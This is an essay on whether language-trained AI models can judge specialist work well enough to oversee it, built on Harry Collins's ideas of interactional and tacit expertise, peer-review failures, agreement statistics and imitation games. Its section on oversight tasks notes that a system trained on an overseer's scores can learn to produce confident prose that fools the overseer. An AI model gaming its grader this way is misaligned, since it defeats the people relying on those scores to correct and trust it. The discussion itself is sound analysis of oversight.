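# Can language-trained models judge expert work well enough to oversee it?

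## Kinds of expertise and what an overseer has to judge

Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a specialist field. People who can do the field's work normally have it, but so do some who cannot, such as a coach who never competed or a manager who could not carry out the procedures of the project he runs. The sociologist Harry Collins coined the term after he had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and could argue physics with them, though he was not a physicist. Institutions routinely rely on such people to judge specialist work. AI models that learned most of what they know from text seem like candidates for the same role, and people already use them to grade answers, review papers and check the output of other models. Whether they do this well enough to oversee experts, human or artificial, depends on what the overseer has to do and how much of the field's knowledge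 is written down.

In the summer of 1998, physicists at Glasgow University had to decide whether colleagues in Moscow had properly run an experiment that the Glasgow group could not run itself. The experiment measured the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals. Q is high when a crystal's vibration dies away slowly, and builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to match them, but nobody outside Moscow had got past about 50 million.

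Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that members of the Glasgow group then spent a week in Moscow, and that a Moscow physicist he calls Chekhov later spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Yet after a few days in Russia the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Moscow results were genuine, and they stayed convinced through months of failure. They once worked for three weeks on a piece of Russian sapphire without measuring a Q above 20 million. Chekhov then told them he had checked the notebooks and that piece was not as good as he had said, but they still believed him. In June 1999, with Chekhov back in Glasgow, they measured a Q above 100 million.

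Anyone could have written down some of their reasons. Energy can leak out of the apparatus in many ways and can hardly leak in, so honest mistakes produce readings that are too low. Other reasons came from watching Chekhov work. He would predict that a certain change would make things worse, and it did. He would keep working for days before he believed a number that Glasgow would have accepted after a morning. When Collins pressed the Glasgow leader to explain his confidence, he answered that "you either trust them or you don't". The trust turned out to be well placed, though Collins notes that cheating would have been very easy. A referee with only the Moscow papers could have worked out the point about energy leaks, but could not have seen how patiently Chekhov worked.

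### What specialists know and do not write down

The Glasgow group lacked tacit knowledge, a term introduced by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Tacit knowledge guides skilled action or judgment, but people have not stated it explicitly, or cannot. This difference matters a good deal for a machine that learns by reading. Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* sorts it into three kinds according to what prevents people from writing it down.

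Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that someone else needs to hear it. A cook who has always used soft butter, for example, leaves the word "soft" out of the recipe. Much of what the Glasgow group learned from Chekhov was of this kind. He hung his crystals on much shorter threads than they did, and nobody had thought to tell them that it mattered.

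Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the trained body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Riders cannot say how they do it, although Collins thinks science could in principle make this knowledge explicit. Collective tacit knowledge is a group's shared sense of what is normal, relevant or credible, and people learn it by taking part in the group. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit given what is now known, though he adds that some genius may do it tomorrow.

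Most skilled activities require all three kinds of knowledge, and they feel alike to a learner, so an outsider who fails at something cannot easily tell which kind he lacks. Relational knowledge becomes available to a model that learns from text once somebody writes it down, as Collins did for the short threads in his account of the sapphire work. An overseer can often do without somatic knowledge, since a referee does not have to hang the crystal. Collective knowledge is the hard case. Well before current models existed, philosophers and sociologists were arguing over whether language alone can convey it.

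### Doing the work and talking about it

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialist field. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, contrast it with interactional expertise, which they say gives people enough understanding of a practice to make sound judgments but not the ability to carry it out. The case for overseers who cannot do the work depends heavily on this strong claim. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, even say that peer review and the assessment of grant applications would be impossible without interactional expertise.

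Collins and Evans also hold that interactional expertise requires long immersion in the talk of the specialists themselves. Classroom study is not enough, and neither is strong engagement with a public controversy. The parents who came to believe that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism had thought hard about the question and had a great deal at stake, but Collins and Evans say they had no interactional expertise in it.

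Doing and talking are hard to tell apart where the work itself consists of language, as Collins and his co-authors concede. This matters more for AI models than for sociologists. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. In one of their examples, an AI reviewer objected that a chemistry program would fail once its training data became nearly redundant. It quoted the line of code responsible and reported that a small reproduction of the code had crashed in that situation. Testing code this way is part of the specialist's own work, but the same model could not have purified a sample of DNA. So "can talk about it but cannot do it" describes a language model fairly in a wet laboratory but poorly in software.

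Domain discrimination is specialists' ability to judge which people and claims in their field to take seriously. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, count it as part of specialist tacit knowledge. In 1996 Joseph Weber, the founder of gravitational-wave detection on Earth, published a paper with a colleague that linked his detections to bursts of gamma rays. If correct, it would have deserved a Nobel Prize. Collins asked around the field in the late 1990s and could find nobody who had read it. Weber's detection claims had lost credibility around 1975, and physicists ignored the new one.

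The paper's wording did not show this. In *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017) ran the paper through the automatic filters that the preprint server arXiv uses to identify doubtful submissions, and the filters did not flag it. The filters compare a submission's word patterns with those of existing research communities. A current language model is far less crude and may also have read what others later wrote about Weber. The test is therefore evidence of how little a reader can tell about a paper's standing from its text alone, but much weaker evidence of what a reader can tell from a whole literature.

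Lack of domain discrimination can do harm. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki urged South African parliamentarians to go online and read the scientific literature on the dangers of AZT, an HIV drug. Some of it was by scientists who had once led the field, but specialists no longer took those papers seriously. Collins and his co-authors repeat an estimate that 10,000 avoidable deaths followed.

### What "language-trained" means in 2026

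A language-trained model is an AI model whose knowledge comes mainly from text. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing. They then train it on human feedback by having people compare its answers and making answers like the preferred ones more likely. After that, they train it on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that have to pass a set of tests. Many models also learn from images, and many can search, open files and run code while they work. Kim and colleagues gave their AI reviewers each paper's figures, supplementary files and source code along with the text.

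The phrase therefore describes where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but not all of its training. The later stages matter for oversight because specialists choose between answers using judgment they may never have put into words, and a model can learn some of that judgment from thousands of their choices. It still learns much less this way than a person would from a week in the laboratory with Chekhov.

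### Five tasks of an overseer

"Oversight" covers at least five tasks, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another.

Ranking is the least specific of these judgments. The judge says which of two pieces of work is better and need not say what is wrong with the worse one. A general sense of quality gained from wide reading may be enough, although it may also lead the judge to reward polish.

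To find an error, an overseer has to identify a specific step and say that it is wrong. Kim and colleagues asked their scientists to judge, for each criticism, whether the problem existed in the paper or the reviewer had misread it.

They asked separately how serious an error was, and only about criticisms that had turned out to be correct. The scientists could call a criticism significant, marginally significant, or so minor that the reviewer should have left it out. The answer depends on field norms, meaning what a specialist community accepts as normal practice and how seriously it takes each departure. Chekhov, for example, pumped the air out of the chamber for about half as long as the Glasgow group did, and accepted a vacuum ten to a hundred times worse. This was the better practice, because trial runs at the higher pressure taught him most of what he needed and he could fit in more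 of them. A careful outsider would have been right that the vacuum was worse, but would probably have mistaken this for a lapse.

An overseer must also decide whom to trust when it cannot check the work or when checking would take too many resources. Among human specialists, this decision rests mostly on domain discrimination. It is less clear what could replace it among AI systems. A model can produce a fluent and confident report with almost no effort, so the report is poor evidence that care went into it.

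An overseer may also have to supply a training signal, which is the most demanding task. Training uses the overseer's scores to change the system that did the work so that it scores higher. An overseer that is fooled by confident prose one time in twenty might be a decent reviewer, but it is poorly suited to training because the system can learn to produce the kind of prose that fools it.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. The supervisor may be a person helped by a model, or a weaker model overseeing a stronger one. Managers and referees have long done something similar with human experts, but they could usually count on another specialist to eventually notice what they had missed. If AI systems come to do work that no human specialist can follow, supervisors will no longer have that check.

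### Agreement with experts, and being right

Most tests of a model grader (a language-trained model that scores, ranks or criticizes work) measure how often it agrees with human experts, because most expert work has no answer key and the truth about it may take years to come out, while a specialist can give a verdict within a week. Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg likewise defend relying on specialists for public decisions that cannot wait, because their current consensus is the best resource available, even though it is not necessarily the truth.

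Peer review can be badly wrong. In December 2010 the journal *Science* published a paper on a bacterium that seemed to build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus. All three reviewers had been enthusiastic. One found the paper "a rare pleasure" to review, according to the excerpts in Sandwalk's *Reviewing the "Arseniclife" Paper* (2013), a post on a science blog. Critics soon objected that the arsenic compound probably contained enough phosphate to keep the bacteria alive, and that the researchers had not purified the DNA well enough before testing it. Two papers in 2012 reported failures to reproduce the findings.

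*Science* retracted the paper in July 2025, and its editors attributed the results to contamination (Retraction Watch, *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper*, 2025). Most of the authors objected. They stand by their data, and one says they dealt with the contamination argument in 2011. The biologist David Sanders, a longstanding critic, calls the referees substantially unqualified and points out that data in the retracted paper's supplementary table showed the problem (*The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good*, 2025).

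If someone had tested a model grader on this paper in 2010, using the reviewers' verdict as the answer key, the model would have got full marks for a review that praised the experiment, but would have failed for one that questioned how the researchers had purified the DNA and recommended rejection.

Experts also disagree with one another, which limits what any agreement score can mean. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues report that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. No grader could have matched both committees, so a model's rate of agreement with an expert means little unless it is compared with the rate between two experts. Even when two reviewers both recommend rejection, they may do so because of entirely different faults.

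There is a statistical trap as well. When one verdict is much more common than the other, two raters will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items the raters agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

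Take two raters who each call 90% of items correct and who agree on 84% of them. That looks respectable. But if each had handed out the same verdicts at random, both would have said "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and "incorrect" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by luck alone. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. With 100 items the verdicts fall out like this:

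| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 82 | 8 |
| Rater A: incorrect | 8 | 2 |

If rater A is the expert and rater B is the model, the model caught two of the ten errors the expert found. Random marking would have caught one. This is close to useless for an overseer whose task is to find errors, and a reader couldn't tell that from the 84% agreement alone.

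Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so values from studies with very different error rates are hard to compare. If the same two raters had each judged half the items to be correct, 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Kappa also corrects only for chance agreement, so two raters who overlook the same errors for the same reason can reach a kappa of 1.

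## Theories of whether a practice can be understood through language alone

Unlike agreement scores, Collins and Evans's theory gives a reason to expect that a person who has never done the work will judge the next case correctly. Collins has since used the same theory to argue that language models fall short.

### From a group's practice to one person's understanding

The theory starts from the later philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein, which holds that a group's understanding of the world comes from both its shared activities and its ways of talking. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, uses an example from the philosopher Peter Winch to illustrate why a community needs both. Surgeons who believe in germs scrub before operating. The scrubbing would look like an empty ritual to someone without the concept of a germ, and the concept would mean little if surgeons went on operating in bloodied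 waistcoats.

Collins and Evans argue that a person can acquire a community's full understanding by taking part in its talk, without ever touching its instruments. They call this the separation principle. They accept that the talk has to come from a community that does the work, because if nobody played tennis, there would be no tennis language to learn.

The best support for the principle is the way specialists ordinarily work together. Gravitational-wave physics needs several practical skills, and Collins points out that each physicist has only one or two. To coordinate their work, they must understand jobs they cannot do, and they learn about those jobs mainly by talking to the people who do them. Someone who can do none of the jobs may therefore lack only one practical skill that any given specialist has.

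Collins and Evans use "understanding" to mean what a person can show in conversation or in answer to questions. They claim that someone who has learned only a field's language can make technical judgments as good as a practitioner's. They also suggest that this knowledge would fade or become distorted without regular contact with practitioners. A model whose training data end on a certain date runs the same risk, at least in a field that changes quickly.

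An argument between Collins and Barry Barish in 2000 illustrates the standard. Barish was the director of LIGO, an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. He told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the big detectors required, and that their extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the big detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, so Collins asked whether power recycling could introduce noise that the prototype had never shown. "Of course," said Barish, though he thought that dealing with such noise would take hard work and that it was not a fundamental obstacle.

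Collins's question was a good one, although he was building on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist. He did not set his own judgment against Barish's. In a later book, which Collins and Evans quote, he wrote that interactional expertise is hardly ever a sufficient basis for such decisions. His reason was social. Barish would act on his judgment and answer for it, while Collins's opinion had no practical consequences. Collins, the best-documented interactional expert, could therefore find a weak point in a specialist's case, as a good reviewer does, but did not think he should decide the matter.

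### The strong interactional hypothesis

Collins and Evans call the strongest form of the separation principle the strong interactional hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a person with only interactional expertise could in principle become fluent enough in a field's language to be indistinguishable from a full contributory expert "in any test involving language alone".

They call this a bold conjecture, after the philosopher of science Karl Popper, because it is meant to provoke attempts to find where it fails. They say it may be wrong. In 2007 they did not really believe it themselves, and they began imitation games with blind people to find its limit. To their surprise, they did not find one. They have since added in a footnote that the hypothesis needs modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

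The hypothesis is also hard to test. Defenders can say that someone who fails had not spent enough time with practitioners, and critics can say that someone who passes learned from more than talk. Collins and Evans acknowledge both problems and say that the conditions for a clean test are rare.

Even if a person can become fluent in a practice through language alone, this tells us less about oversight than it seems to. The theory describes what someone could attain under the best conditions, and most people who oversee specialists have had nothing like them. Someone who can pass for a surgeon in conversation may also be unable to spot a bad operation, so the claim that fluent outsiders judge as well as practitioners needs separate evidence.

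### Whether understanding needs a body

These ideas grew partly out of a debate about whether computers need bodies to be intelligent. In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent". The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth, yet according to Sacks she spoke fluently. Lenat argued that if Madeleine could learn a language with so little use of her body, a computer could do so without a human-like body.

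In a 1996 review of Dreyfus's work, Collins agreed with Lenat about the body, but he still thought that computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could bring one up in a society. Wittgenstein had said that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus attributed this to the lion's body, because its knees do not bend as ours do and so it would not share our concept of a chair. Collins answered that what matters is the company the lion keeps, and that a cub with the potential for conversation, raised among people, would learn to talk about chairs as they do. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) makes the general claim that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but an individual among them can learn it without such a body.

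Selinger and Mix objected that Collins misunderstood what it is to have a body in *On interactional expertise* (2004). The philosopher Evan Selinger developed the objection in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), a four-part exchange with Dreyfus and Collins. He argued that people need their bodies to acquire a first language, and challenged Collins to show how something without a body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had shown less than he had thought about the irrelevance of the body. But he maintained that Selinger's argument required only a vestigial body, and that the interesting question was how far people can extrapolate from very little sensory experience.

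Dreyfus thought that both men had a point but that full understanding still requires bodily engagement. He wrote that someone who has mastered the way surgeons talk does not understand surgery unless he can tell thousands of cuts apart and judge which is appropriate. Collins replied that one could learn to talk fluently about the cuts, including what they are for, without being able to tell them apart on sight. Dreyfus and Collins could both be right about such a person, who could question a surgeon's plan but could not notice a wrong cut while watching the operation.

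Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, noted that all parties to the debate agreed that intelligence requires tacit knowledge but disagreed about how people acquire it. Dreyfus stressed having a body, and Collins stressed belonging to a society.

By 2020 Collins had made a further concession, calling his earlier agreement with Lenat "over-hasty". Madeleine's body was unusual, but she had a human brain, which had evolved alongside human bodies and speech. Cats and dogs grow up in human households with every opportunity to learn, and none has come close to holding a conversation. A computer does not inherit a human brain either. Collins left open whether engineers could build an equivalent, and thought that deep learning was promising but had not yet achieved this.

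Language models have since become fluent writers without a body or an evolutionary history. This largely answers Selinger's challenge, at least for written language. It also fits Collins's older view, since the models learned from people who did have bodies. It is still unclear whether fluency indicates the same abilities in a model as in a person. A person who talks like a gravitational-wave physicist has almost certainly spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, so their fluency is good evidence that they have learned whatever else those years teach. A model's fluency is weaker evidence of this because the model became fluent without spending those years.

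### How much immersion, and of what kind

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans, thinks they underrate practice. *Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise* (Ribeiro, 2013) links different kinds of experience to different kinds of tacit knowledge, and compares this scheme with the accounts of novices training to run a nickel plant in Brazil. Ribeiro distinguishes learning from talk alone, from talk while also seeing the work, and from doing the work. In a later paper, he and Lima argued that the type of immersion determines what a person can understand.

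Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that seeing the work makes learning more efficient but is not necessary. The trainees unsurprisingly found it helpful to visit their future workplace, but this does not show what a longer immersion in talk could have achieved. Ribeiro and Lima had also stressed how much bodily life Madeleine had. People fed, washed and carried her, and she could feel loved or sad. Collins and Evans grant this for the sake of argument, but ask where she got her understanding of other people's lives if not from conversation.

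This is a fair answer to the claim that talk can never be enough, but it is less useful for choosing an overseer, because time is limited. The Glasgow physicists had read the Moscow papers for years, but it took a few days in Moscow to convince them. If seeing the work saves that much time, a judge who can learn only from talk will usually know less in practice, even if talk could be enough in principle.

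Other critics would make the concept more inclusive. Plaisance and Kennedy want to count people who can "interact interestingly" and productively with contributory experts, and hope to bring a wider range of people into technical decisions. The phrase comes from a definition that Collins and Evans published in 2002. Collins and Evans reply that they wrote it to persuade sociologists to take expertise seriously, and that it describes what someone needs to study a science, which is less than they need to contribute to one. If the definition were used to decide who can judge work in a field, it would admit people who wrongly believe they understand the field. Current language models would meet it easily, so it is of little use for deciding which of them can be trusted as graders.

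To keep the standard high, Collins and Evans propose asking how long a candidate has spent talking with the specialists and what sort of question would expose him in an imitation game. He should also have domain discrimination without formal explanation. They add that a definition that never excludes anyone is suspect.

According to Collins and Evans, Goddiksen, another critic, would count classroom education as a way to gain interactional expertise. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte defended the original concept in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, arguing that Goddiksen had removed its social side and that people acquire collective tacit knowledge through immersion. Collins and Evans agree, and say that a teaching assistant has expertise in science as taught in classrooms, which is far from science at the research frontier. This dispute bears on models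 more directly than the one about bodies, because a model gets most of its physics from textbooks, papers and websites, which are closer to the classroom than to the talk of colleagues at work.

### What models lack, according to Collins and Thorne

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) divides human upbringing into three stages. In the family, a child learns to speak and acquires basic moral ideas, including the idea of truth. At school, the child learns to write and meets their first technical concepts. Higher education or an apprenticeship then teaches specialist language and skills. Language models start most of the way through the school stage, born, as Collins puts it, "into a body of text".

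Collins thinks the main thing models lack is restriction on the opinions they learn from. Families and research groups keep most opinions out, which gives a newcomer a stable world to learn. On the internet, an eccentric view can look much like an accepted one. Collins imagines a newborn baby who can read, with access to the whole internet and nobody to guide it. The baby would be conscious but would still form no stable picture of the world, so his objection does not depend on whether machines are conscious. Developers do correct their models later through human feedback, which he calls retrospective socialization.

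Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply the argument to research. They say that new scientific knowledge develops mostly in conversation within small closed groups, and that some of it gets into print later. One of their examples is an early carbon dioxide laser. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group were likely to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which gave it low inductance, so it did little to oppose a sudden pulse of current. People could pass on the arrangement before anyone had explained why it mattered.

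Specialists also decide in these conversations which papers to ignore, as Collins found when he asked physicists about a fringe paper. Collins and Thorne say models miss the conversations partly because they make little use of speech and partly because they are "not invited into the forums" where specialists talk. Collins and Thorne expect machines to be more useful in what they call hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology, where researchers hardly disagree about procedures and assumptions. If they are right, model graders should agree with specialists less as the work gets closer to unsettled questions, and researchers could measure that.

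### Which obstacles come from text itself

Much of this argument is about models' access to conversation, and a laboratory can record and transcribe its meetings. Collins and Thorne also treat emails and text messages, which are already text, as a continuation of conversation once colleagues have got to know each other face to face. A model that worked in a laboratory and had permission to read its messages would have some of the talk that they say models lack.

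Collins and Thorne concede that the technology can already handle speech fluently, and that a model could perhaps join a group of gravitational-wave physicists and learn from their talk as Collins did over 45 years. But they think it would be dangerous to make speech a regular source of training data, because nobody could control so much new material the way a closed research group controls its own discussions. That is a good reason to select recordings carefully, but it does not rule out that a model could learn from them.

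Text is a poor record of what specialists show but do not say. A transcript of Chekhov's week in Glasgow would contain his predictions but little sign of his patience, which a video would capture better.

It is harder to give a model the experience of taking part. Collins listened to physicists and argued with them, and they told him where he was wrong. A recording would give a model only other people's arguments. A model working in a laboratory could argue with the specialists itself, but it would benefit only if they corrected it and it retained the corrections after the conversation. How much of socialization depends on taking part is an open question.

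Collins and Thorne also say that learning from talk requires a structured exposure. A model that joined the gravitational-wave physicists would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, and they point out that Collins lacked one too. If physicists' judgments require that apprenticeship, then 45 years of specialist talk did not make Collins as good a judge as the physicists, and Collins and Evans claimed too much for talk. But if Collins could judge well enough without it, its absence is no reason to rule out a model. The two cases differ somewhat, because a model has read far more general physics than Collins has but has heard none of the specialists' talk.

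The weakest part of Collins and Thorne's case is the claim that models seem to get cleverer only because people have written more for them to learn from. They support it with a new variant of a well-known probability puzzle. They accept that design and training can also improve a model, but training on checkable tasks weakens their claim more than they acknowledge, because it can reinforce a successful method that nobody has ever written about. Collins himself describes machines that became unbeatable at chess by playing millions of games against themselves. Such training works only where something can check the answer. No program can check whether a physicist is worth listening to, or how serious a lapse in procedure is, so much of the argument still holds for domain discrimination and field norms.

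### Tacit knowledge inside a network

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the disputes over what models can do to deep disagreements about language and cognition. One such disagreement is about where to look for knowledge. Collins looks in groups, while other philosophers, including Martin Davies, look inside the individual system. In 1990 Davies gave "tacit knowledge" a different meaning from Collins's. In Davies's sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when it contains a structure that carries out the rule and causes the matching behaviour, without storing the rule as a statement. A system that behaves as if it followed the rule but lacks such a structure does not have tacit knowledge of it.

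*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains Davies's three conditions with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. First, the network's inputs and outputs must mean something, which Davies calls semantic description. Second, it must have causal systematicity, meaning that one internal mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another handles every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers but would fail this condition. Third, it must have what Davies calls syntactic structure, meaning that the sentences about the Eiffel Tower share an internal feature that sends them all to the same mechanism.

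Davies thought that neural networks of the usual kind could not meet the condition of syntactic structure, because they represent a word differently in different contexts. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" is likely to differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the network's representations of the two phrases share no identical feature. Budding replies that the patterns only have to be similar. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough for the model to put the lists through the same processing.

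Her main evidence is an experiment that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it stopped giving the correct answer, then restored the activity bit by bit to see which parts brought the answer back. Parts of the network's middle layers were important. The researchers then changed the values stored there to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. The edits carried over to rewordings of the same question, as one would expect if a single mechanism produced the answer to all of them. Changing one memorised sentence would not have affected the other wordings.

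Budding calls the evidence preliminary and sets aside whether such a structure is knowledge in the stronger sense that involves beliefs and concepts. Still, if she is right, it is a mistake to dismiss a model's judgments by saying that it can only repeat sentences it has read.

People can easily state where the Eiffel Tower is, however, so this knowledge is tacit only inside the network. Collins is asking about knowledge that specialists have never put into words, and an experiment on well-known facts cannot show whether a model has acquired any of it. Based on Davies's conditions, researchers could test for this by looking for a single mechanism behind a model's verdicts on papers that specialists ignore, altering that mechanism, and seeing whether the verdicts all change together.

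## Imitation games in which specialists question outsiders

Sociologists can test what someone has learned by having specialists question them, without examining a brain or a network. In an imitation game, a judge from a group questions a member of that group and someone pretending to be one, then tries to tell them apart. Collins and Evans use these games to look for interactional expertise.

The imitation game was originally a parlour game in which a man pretended to be a woman, and Alan Turing adapted it for machines in 1950. Collins (2017) points out in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that, by Turing's standard, a machine should count as intelligent if it was as good at pretending to be a woman as a man was. Most later Turing tests dropped this comparison and measure only whether the machine passes for human. Collins and Evans went back to human players and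 kept a comparison.

### How a game works

In the standard version, three people sit apart and exchange text messages. The judge and one player belong to the group under study, and the other player pretends to. The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight, and sees both players' answers side by side. At the end, the judge says which player is pretending, how confident they are, and why.

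A single game shows little, because the judge may have asked poor questions. Researchers therefore run the game in both directions and use the difference between the results as evidence. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes how Collins and Evans did this with blind and sighted people. In the "identify" condition, a blind judge questioned a blind person and a sighted pretender, and the researchers expected the judge to spot the pretender. In the "chance" condition, a sighted judge questioned a sighted person and a blind pretender, and the researchers expected the judge to do no better than guessing.

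The comparison is needed because a pretender passes when the judge fails to detect them, and judges can fail for many reasons. In the late 1980s Collins tried to show that women were better than men at spotting men who pretended to be women, but he found no such advantage. Collins and Evans now partly attribute this to a noisy design. With a better version of the game, judges of both sexes catch pretenders more often than chance.

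Most published results compare the pass rates of whole groups, and Collins and Evans say that one can infer nothing from such figures about what any individual can do. Group pass rates suit questions such as how well a majority understands a minority, which the Cardiff group has studied in several countries with around 200 games at a time. They are less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular person or model to judge.

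### Colour, pitch and sight

The first games designed with interactional expertise in mind began in 2004. Colour-blind people have listened to talk about colour all their lives, while people with normal colour vision seldom hear the colour-blind discuss what they see, so Collins and Evans expected the colour-blind to be better at passing as members of the other group. In the Scientific American interview *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins says that people with normal colour vision could not tell the colour-blind from others with normal colour vision, even when they knew what was going on.

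A second experiment used perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. People who have it live among people who don't, so the theory predicts that they will be better at pretending to lack it than others are at pretending to have it. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, gives no figures for either experiment but says readers will be able to work out who succeeded best. The perfect-pitch result is the weaker of the two as support for learning through talk, because someone pretending to lack perfect pitch mostly has to leave something out, which is easier than describing an ability one has never had.

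Blindness was meant to be a harder case. Collins reports that blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. The groups were small, but the difference is very large.

A 2008 review in American Scientist of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* called these experiments "rather strange" because they treat ordinary perception as a form of expertise. The objection has some force, since nobody has to train for years to see red. But testing perception also makes the experiment fairly clean, because a colour-blind person cannot have gained the missing experience informally, as a sociologist in a laboratory might.

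Independent evidence suggests that language conveys a good deal about colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes research by Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. The blind participants had a rich understanding of colour, which the researchers attribute to language alone. The study was not an imitation game, so its findings don't depend on how good the judges were.

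### Street crossings described by blind and sighted people

Arsal and colleagues changed the design so that every judge saw the same material. In the first phase, they asked eight blind and eight sighted people to think aloud while imagining crossing a road at traffic lights. Each person did this twice, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group, which produced 32 descriptions.

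In the second phase, 221 other people judged the descriptions one at a time. They were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who seldom met anyone blind, and 39 sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around. The specialists had master's degrees and an average of 13 years in the job. They resemble professional overseers more than any other group in these games does, because they assess a skill they don't rely on themselves.

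Judges had a tendency to call descriptions genuine, so the researchers used a measure that separates this habit from the ability to tell the two kinds apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of genuine descriptions that a judge calls genuine, and F is the share of pretended ones that the judge calls genuine. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the judge did no better than guessing. The percentages in the table show how often an unbiased judge with each d′ would be right if half the descriptions were genuine.

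| Judges | Blind people or sighted pretenders? | Sighted people or blind pretenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| Sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

Blind judges were clearly better than ordinary sighted judges at catching sighted pretenders, as the theory predicts. Some of this advantage may have come from the length of the accounts. Honest accounts by blind people averaged 338 words and those by sighted pretenders averaged 184, so a judge who trusted the longer accounts would have done well.

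Contrary to the theory, sighted judges caught the blind pretenders more often than chance, although Collins and Evans had found that blind people usually passed. The two kinds of description were about equally long, so length can't explain this. Arsal and colleagues suggest that people who have never seen may be unable to describe what seeing is like, as Dreyfus would have expected. The change of design may matter too. Sighted people rely heavily on their eyes to cross a road, and one long monologue may expose a pretender in ways that short answers do not. Together, the two studies don't settle how far a lifetime of listening can replace sight.

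Blind judges could not reliably identify the blind people who were pretending to be sighted. The judges had presumably learned about sighted street-crossing the same way the pretenders had, so they had no way to notice the mistakes in the pretenders' answers.

The specialists' score for catching sighted pretenders fell about halfway between those of the other two groups. It was not significantly higher than that of ordinary sighted judges (p = 0.076), and Arsal and colleagues conclude that the specialists' insight appears to be no better. That conclusion is too strong, because a study with 39 specialists could easily have missed a modest advantage. The result does cast doubt on the assumption that 13 years of professional contact bring a large advantage.

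Other researchers have applied the game to medicine. Arsal and colleagues cite work by Wehrens and Walters on how well health professionals understand their patients' experiences, and a proposal by Evans and Crocker to use the game in training medical practitioners. Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions* mentions a Danish project on whether midwives without children can answer questions about childbirth well enough to convince mothers. These games reverse the usual roles, because the patient is the specialist and the professional is the outsider. A midwife who failed might still be excellent at delivering babies, since she would have shown only that she did not know what giving birth is like.

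### A sociologist among the physicists

The best-known game tested one person, the sociologist Harry Collins. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions and emailed them through an intermediary, who hid everyone's identity. Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. Nine other physicists from the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

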